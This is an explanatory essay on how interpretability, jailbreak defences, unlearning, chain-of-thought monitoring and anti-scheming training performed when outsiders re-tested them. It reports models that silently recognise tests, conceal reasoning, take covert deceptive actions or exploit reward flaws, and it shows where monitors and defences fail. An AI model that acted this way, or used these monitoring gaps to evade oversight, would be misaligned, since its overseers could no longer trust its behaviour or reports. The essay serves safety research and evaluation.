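A language model may output a false statement even though its activations contain the correct answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) announced a way to recover that answer without using statements labeled true or false. This would be valuable for safety because people can't label examples when they don't know the answer.

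The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations for each pair by making this quantity as small as possible:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

p₊ is the probability that the classifier gives to the statement, and p₋ is the probability it gives to the negation. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second term stops the classifier from answering 50 percent to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4 percent more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted models to give wrong answers.

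A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the same conditions. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A classifier could give the statement a probability of 1 and its negation 0 whenever "banana" appears, and do the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the quantity above is zero and the classifier gets a perfect score without learning anything about truth.

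Farquhar and colleagues then showed experimentally that such methods can detect whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. The accuracy figures from 2022 may still be right, since truth may have been the most prominent feature in those ten sets. But it might not be when a model is trying to deceive people, which is when a lie detector would matter most. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that don't use labels to have a similar problem, for example in separating what a model knows from what a character it is playing would believe.

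### What Anthropic claimed for SAEs

In October 2023, Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had split the activity of a one-layer network into features that people found much easier to interpret than the network's neurons. The company said in its announcement that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

The May 2024 paper extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and described features for deception, flattery, bias and dangerous code. Anthropic said it had found only a small part of what the model represented, and that finding a full set would have taken far more computing power than training the model. It also said it still had to show that the features could make models safer. None of the later tests contradicts these statements.

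In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology-related task. This narrower claim was much easier to check because it specified a task and a baseline, but the result came from a single dataset.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets. They knew of only two earlier negative results. In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were worse than single neurons at separating geographic facts. Farrell and colleagues found that simpler methods were better than SAEs at removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model.

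One of the 113 tasks was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The comparison went as follows:

1. The researchers ran labelled sentences, up to 1,024 for each task, through Google's Gemma 2 9B model and recorded its activations at the last token (a word or part of a word).
2. They trained ordinary probes on those activations, using five standard methods.
3. For the SAE probe, they passed the same activations through an existing SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between sentences with and without the phrase, and trained a linear probe on those.
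4. They let the user of each toolkit pick its best probe on one set of examples, then scored that probe on a fresh set. One toolkit held only ordinary probes, and the other had SAE probes as well.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the "living room" task, one SAE feature scored 0.99 by itself. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase but not the French one. Someone who saw only a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have known about that gap.

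With plenty of data, SAE probes scored best on 14 of the 113 tasks during selection, but choosing them slightly lowered the average score on new examples. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, expecting SAEs to do better. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half the examples. SAEs did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions.

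To find out why Anthropic's team had seen an advantage, Kantamneni and colleagues let their own probes use every token in the text on 60 of the datasets. The Anthropic team's probes had done this, while the probes in the main comparison had used only the last token.

| Text available to the SAE probe | Text available to the ordinary probe | Share of datasets where SAEs won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
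| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whole text | Whole text | 8.7% |

SAEs look promising in the middle row only because the ordinary probe used less of the text. Anthropic gave its ordinary probe the whole text too, but combined the tokens in a way that works poorly for raw activations. Anthropic may also have picked one of the few datasets on which SAEs outperform ordinary probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to the dataset. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels admit they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger baseline.

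The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to succeed, which makes their negative result more credible. They also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test in which they trained probes to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts that used a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

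Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A probe that used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed from the SAE's features. This probe did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

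Smith and colleagues then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They planned to study reasoning models, models deliberately made deceptive, and differences between models. They wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. But they kept SAEs as a tool and said they had not committed to abandoning them.

Google DeepMind had trained and released a large set of SAEs, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. However, the two studies are less independent than they look, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both and the main experiments in both used Gemma 2 9B with Google DeepMind's SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their core results on a Llama model.

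### Steering, random seeds and random networks

Three other teams published tests in January 2025. Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering, which the Golden Gate demonstration had made famous. Asking for a concept in the prompt was the best way to make a model bring it up. The best detection method compared the model's average activity on texts with and without the concept. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

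Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs several times on the same data from the same model, changing only the random initial weights. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the runs shared only about 30 percent of their features. No single run can therefore provide a definitive list of what a model represents, though each may have found a different part of a much larger set of real concepts.

Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the saliency checks to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, then used the standard automated test of how well a short description fits a feature. The scores were similar to those for trained models. Some patterns in text survive even in a network that has learned nothing, so a high score can't show that the model learned the concept. This doesn't make the features of trained models meaningless.

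### The case for SAEs as a way to discover concepts

Peng and colleagues defended sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Most of the failed tests began with a concept that researchers had already named. Such tests favour probes, which learn from labelled examples, but an SAE may help people who don't yet know what to look for.

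The teams that reported negative results also found some support for this view. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. An ordinary probe might have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. They removed these differences before the comparison, which they acknowledged put SAEs at a slight disadvantage.

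Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The output of one SAE feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the feature was often right. Using a vote among three language models, the researchers estimated that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe could also identify the mislabelled sentences, but the researchers only thought to check this after using the SAE. On those sentences, the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe.

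A fair test of discovery would give investigators the same problem with and without SAEs and count how often each group solved it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this at Anthropic, where Kantamneni now worked. Investigators audited the misaligned Claude Haiku, which its trainers had deliberately taught to exploit known flaws in the system that scores answers during training.

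Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably improve the AI auditor's success in any set-up. They had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the quirks. In earlier work at Anthropic, AI auditors had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents used to train the misaligned model. So an SAE may help people discover a concept mainly when the concept appears often enough in the SAE's training data, and an investigator can't know in advance whether it does.

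### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary words. This saves people the work of interpreting thousands of features. But a verbaliser also has its own knowledge, so a good guess can look like a reading of the other model's activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two early verbalisers, Patchscopes and LIT. In one task, a text mentioned a country and the verbaliser had to name that country's currency from the activations. The baseline was a model that received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six tasks of this kind.

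| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

LIT could have got its answers by recovering the input text from the activations and then using its own general knowledge. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the text from the activations and gave it to an ordinary model, the results matched LIT's on most tasks. They also tested a verbaliser that knew facts the model it was describing had never learned. The verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge and so described the other model incorrectly.

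*Activation Oracles* (December 2025) describes a more flexible verbaliser, called an oracle. The researchers insert activations into the oracle's prompt in place of placeholder tokens, and can then ask it any question about them. They train the oracle to classify activations, predict nearby words and answer questions about a model's instructions. They then test it on information that appears nowhere in the text, such as a secret trained into the model.

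That is the right kind of test, because the text-only baseline can't find the answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formalizes this point. A monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on information missing from the transcript.

An oracle doesn't indicate how sure it is of its answers, so two outside researchers later compared five ways to estimate this (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*). They tested four oracles on models that each had a secret word. The best approach was to have the oracle score each possible answer if the auditor could list them, and otherwise to ask the oracle 20 times and see how often its answers agreed. An investigator of a real model will rarely have a list of possible secrets, and the second approach still needs a few known secrets for tuning.

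### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, adds a check to the verbaliser. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for making the copy close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as follows:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the copy) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

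A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect copy. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. The tool's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, since the training data confirmed a guess that came from it.

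The researchers also claim that the method can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They measured suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. They also measured it in 4 percent of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work. Measured suspicion rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations toward or away from the idea of a test, and it fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic. But on a test in which the model could blackmail someone, the method detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

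Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was headlined "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paper clearly reports that longer training did not make the tool's false statements about the text any rarer. It also reports that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. They argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as "the man drinking champagne" may point a waiter to the right guest even if the glass holds sparkling water. Their argument is conceptual, but it is consistent with the false statements that Anthropic found.

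An outside experiment gave more encouraging results. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and put the difference into words, which revealed the secret for most of the models. Finding a planted word is easier than finding an unknown motive, but the text alone could not have revealed the word.

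In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks. They also found that every score improves early in training, but long training can make some of those results worse. Mossing had worked on Anthropic's original paper, so this is only partly an outside test.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. It takes less compute than Anthropic's other new method from that year.

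A Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. The researchers calculate one from a middle layer to the last layer, then average it over many positions in 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is:

word scores = W × J × h

h is the activation, J is the averaged Jacobian, and W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one sentence. If a text mentions Michael Jordan, the lens may show "basketball" at the name itself, well before the model has any reason to say it.

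Anthropic claims that the words the lens shows belong to a small store of concepts the model reasons with, similar in function to what people can consciously report. During safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", even when the model's answer did not mention a test. The researchers acknowledge that the lens is approximate. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

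Anthropic sent an advance draft of its global workspace paper to an outside reviewer, who repeated several of the experiments on the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* judges the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. The reviewer was impressed that changing an intermediate concept could change the model's final answer, but was less convinced by experiments that deleted words such as "fake" and then found more bad behaviour. The deletion might only have stopped the model from saying those words.

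The method was also easy to reproduce. The reviewer's team needed only 25 texts instead of 1,000 for its main replication, and it built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight chips.

A commenter on the review tested whether a lens could detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words, and this lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the new lens performed worse than an older, simpler one at all 11 layers of a small model and at 22 of 23 layers of a larger one. That result is weak evidence because the experimenter was a self-described beginner, the models were old and tiny, and the simpler lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

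### An independent test of three methods

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) is the most informative outside test. It examined whether interpretability methods can detect when a model silently recognises a test. Researchers normally can't check this because they don't know what the model has recognised. The team, based in Tübingen, therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, and to leave any such suspicion out of its reasoning.

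The symbol § seemed to work as a label, since the model used it less than 1 percent of the time when the instructions said that the conversation was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
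|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' chats | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for test awareness | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, another set for test awareness | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

On the Triggers set, none of the three methods did better than guessing. The medians probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tried ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 ways of questioning the oracle, and the table shows the best of each. A copy of the model without the oracle's special training reached 0.580 with the best of the same 18 ways of questioning, so that training added little.

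Linear probes had been almost perfect in Google DeepMind's test. Their weaker result here suggests that success depends heavily on the property being detected and on the training examples. Labeled examples of harmful requests are plentiful, but the probes for test awareness had to learn from explicit statements in the original model's output, or from prompts that stated whether a test was under way.

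The experiment used only one model, and § tracked whether a question looked like a test much more closely than it tracked suspicion about a user's motives. Some of the apparent failure may therefore be due to the label. Donnelly and colleagues also did not test natural language autoencoders, so no outside group has yet checked Anthropic's claim that these can detect silent test awareness against known answers.

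### How long each claim waited for a re-test

A re-test counts as serious in the table if people outside the original team checked the method against known answers, compared it with a method that takes less compute, tested it on a damaged network, or repeated its main experiments on another model.

| Claim and date | Time to first serious re-test | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows why a network chose a label (2014) | Almost 4 years | Failed when the network was random; passed a modified check in 2021 |
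| A classifier finds a model's knowledge without labels (December 2022) | 1 year | Finds the most prominent feature, which may not be truth |
| SAEs split activity into meaningful features (October 2023) | 11 months | Usually lose to simpler methods on known concepts; some value for discovery |
| Patchscopes puts a model's activations into words (January 2024) | 20 months | Did worse than a model that saw only the text |
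| SAE probes slightly outperform ordinary ones (October 2024) | 4 months | Advantage mostly disappeared across many datasets |
| Activation oracles answer questions about activations (December 2025) | 5 months | Confidence can be estimated on secret words; weak on silent test awareness |
| Natural language autoencoders explain activations (May 2026) | 5 months | Revealed most planted words; explanations need separate confirmation |
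| The Jacobian lens shows concepts a model is using (July 2026) | None; a reviewer had the draft | Main effects appeared in another model; unreliable on silent test awareness |

The waits for re-tests have become much shorter, partly because companies now release models and tools that outsiders can use. The outcomes for the 2026 methods are the least settled, since each has been tested for only a few months.

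These eight claims are not a random sample, so the share that disappointed is not a base rate for interpretability. Researchers tend to re-test prominent claims, which are often the most ambitious. A surprising failure also attracts more readers than a routine confirmation, which would make the record look worse than it should. But researchers rarely re-test methods that nobody adopted, much as 74 of the 101 medical promises never reached a published randomised trial. Leaving those methods out makes the record look better.

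## Experiments that re-tested other safety techniques

Like interpretability methods, defences against manipulated inputs and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models did worse when outsiders tested them. The defences have the worst record, and they are the only techniques that reviewers have re-tested in large enough groups to give a rough base rate.

### Defences against manipulated inputs

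Changes too small for a person to notice in a photograph can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Chatbots are vulnerable to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. Researchers have published many defences, often reporting low attack success rates.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 of the newer defences it examined, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models. Its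 attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although the inventors of most of them had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

| Re-test | Defences examined | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 34 | 2 |

Two of 34 is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 19 percent. The failures did not surprise people in the field. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already written in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", largely, they said, because it is hard to test security well.

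The 2018 review is the closest of the three to a cohort study, because it took the defences from one conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. It left out two with mathematical proofs. If those two count as having held, the share that held rises from 2 of 9 to 4 of 11 for that conference, and to 11 percent overall. The later reviews picked defences to cover a range of techniques, so they may have favoured ones that looked breakable. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three reviews, so they are less independent than they look.

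Withstanding the attacks in 2018 was a modest achievement. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack can succeed. The two defences that held could have failed since. Even with the better of the two, the network classified only 47 percent of the altered images correctly.

However, experts with plenty of time ran these tests, and a defence that fails against them may still stop casual misuse. Some simple safeguards have done well at narrow jobs. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups for keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is easier than blocking dangerous advice,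 because a program can search for a known secret but advice can take any form.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested defences on a fixed list of attacks and then against an attacker who could try ten times. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, and on one model the fixed list had ranked two defences in the wrong order. Combining several defences worked best, but the attacker still succeeded on up to 45 percent of the harmful behaviours tested, and the model refused more harmless requests. A funder should therefore treat a result from a fixed list of attacks as the most protection a defence is likely to give.

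The 6 percent rate applies best to techniques that somebody will try to defeat. Most interpretability tools have not faced such attempts, and a researcher can still learn something from an SAE that performs worse than a linear probe. But a tool meant to catch a model that hides its aims would face them, so for that use the record of these defences may be a better guide than the record of interpretability.

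### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model trained on much of the internet may contain information that would help someone build a weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for this information, but a jailbreak can get around a refusal. "Unlearning" is supposed to solve this by removing the information from the model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also published an unlearning method, later known as RMU, that greatly lowered models' scores on these questions while mostly preserving their general knowledge. They reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the lost knowledge, though they presented unlearning as only one part of a larger solution.

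Seven months later, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the knowledge had gone or had only become harder to reach. They retaught models some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For example, learning when one historical event took place should not help a model date an unrelated one. They measured the result as follows:

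recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after reteaching ÷ original model's accuracy after the same reteaching

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method Deeb and Roger tested on knowledge from the models' original training. At 88 percent, if the original model scored 70 percent, the unlearned one would score about 62 percent. A model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing among four answers, a recovery rate of 36 percent. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looks more durable when researchers test it on facts they have only just taught the model, as some evaluations do.

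Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, re-tested five methods by trying harder to extract the hazardous knowledge and by checking whether the models could still answer safe questions on closely related topics. The table shows the biology results for Llama 3 8B. Guessing on the hazardous questions would score 25 percent.

| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, strongest extraction attempt | Safe questions on related topics |
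|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69% | Not reported | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on the standard test in the second column, but only RMU kept the knowledge hidden when testers tried to extract it. However, the RMU model also lost most of its safe knowledge of related biology. Standard tests can miss this damage. On a second model, Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered the general-knowledge score by only about one point, while the score on related safe questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. An AI model wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones, so the exact size of the loss in biology is uncertain.

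RMU's good result here is consistent with the 88 percent because Diamant and colleagues changed only what they typed into the model, while Deeb and Roger changed the model's parameters. RMU may therefore be somewhat useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, which is the main case Li and colleagues had in mind. It offers much less protection for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

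Unlearning has done no better with personal data. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 published methods on private facts in a model's parameters and found none that demonstrably removed them. One intervention stopped the model from revealing the facts and left it usable, but it worked by corrupting the input. The team also placed secrets in the prompt or in files the model could search. A model working as an agent revealed them on 22 to 86 percent of queries, but standard benchmarks detected no leak because they test only what is in the parameters.

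More progress has come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents about hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

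Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one filter caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it removed were unwanted. Leading developers increasingly filter their data anyway. A funder who backed unlearning in 2024 would have had the right goal but probably chosen the wrong method.

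### Reading a model's written reasoning

In its award, MIT Technology Review also praised chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on a model writing down the considerations that affect its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They usually can't observe that process, so they change something in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, they may add a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably influenced the answer, so faithful reasoning would mention it.

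mention rate = answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Suppose a hint influences 10 of 100 answers and the model mentions it in a quarter of those 10. Discarding every answer whose reasoning mentions the hint would leave 97.5 answers on average, 7.5 of them influenced. The share of influenced answers would fall only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent. If the model mentioned the hint 90 percent of the time, the share would fall to 1.1 percent.

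Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. The comparison used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, an opinion that might sway the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test without planted hints. The researchers asked pairs of questions whose correct answers had to differ, and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

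The measured rate also depends on which text researchers read. Reasoning models write a private draft before the answer that users see, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the draft may be more faithful than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in models that anyone can download. A developer who reads the drafts may learn about influences that never appear in the answer.

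Monitoring may still catch a complicated plan even if models rarely mention the simple hints they use. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without reasoning about it, but it probably needs to write out the steps of a long deception. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint tests with hints that models could use only by working through them in writing, and the models almost always revealed what they were doing. This fits with OpenAI's success in catching a model that cheated on coding tests.

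Short thoughts are harder to catch, and some of them matter for safety. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues often measured a suspicion of being tested that the model never wrote down. *Lie to Me* describes a related problem, in which a model's reasoning looks faithful but leaves out a key factor. Signs of misconduct in the reasoning are therefore good evidence of a problem, but their absence is much weaker evidence that there is none.

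### Training against deception

Developers can also try to train deception out of a model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) announced a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles against deception and trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about them before acting. One principle forbids covert actions, and another tells the model to report any it discovers. They tested the models in more than 180 situations that different researchers had built and that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

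A thirtyfold reduction in deception in unfamiliar situations is a strong result, but in conversations that resembled ordinary use, the training reduced deception by only a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two reductions are not directly comparable because the tests used different methods. OpenAI did not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

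One possible reason is that the models recognised the more artificial tests. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers inserted the thought that this was a test into a model's reasoning, and more common when they removed such thoughts. The training had also made the models more likely to recognise a test, which could improve their scores without making them more honest.

As an invented example, suppose a model acts covertly 10 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of cases, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10 percent, or 8 percent. If training makes it suspect a test in 90 percent of cases and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, but the model behaves as badly as before whenever it thinks a situation is real. OpenAI did not claim that test awareness explained the whole improvement,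 and the fall in deception in realistic conversations suggests that it doesn't.

Ordinary training to make models more capable also made them better at recognising tests, so the problem may grow. To correct for a model's suspicions, researchers would need to know what they are, but none of the three interpretability methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably detect unspoken suspicion.

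OpenAI itself reported these difficulties and the rare but serious failures that remained after training, so its announcement is more informative than many declarations of success. But a reader who remembers only the thirtyfold figure will expect far more from the technique than the results from the realistic conversations justify.

### Whether a rising safety score shows separate progress

A developer may also announce that a new model scores higher than the last one on a safety benchmark. The score may have risen only because the new model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks allow general improvements to be mistaken for progress in safety.

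They began by giving each model a single capability score, using 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the results on the same scale and combined them in a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + w₁₂ × result₁₂

The weights came from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combination of results that separates the models most. For 26 chat models, this one score captured about 71 percent of the variation across the 12 tests.

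They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hardly distinct from a capability test. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

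| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI on difficult material | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
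| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a larger model, without using any safety technique. Some other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, which matters just as much because it shows that some risks grew as models became more capable.

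The Brier score, on which Casper's forecasts did well, shows how one number can mix safety with ability. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the second mostly reflects how often the model is right. Suppose one model is always 80 percent confident and is right 80 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A stronger model is always 95 percent confident but is right only 90 percent of the time, so its score is 0.0025 + 0.09, or 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model gets the better score even though only its confidence is too high. Among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first part alone.

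A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if the improvement comes from greater capability. But if the next model would have brought that improvement anyway, a grant for a truthfulness technique may have added little. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

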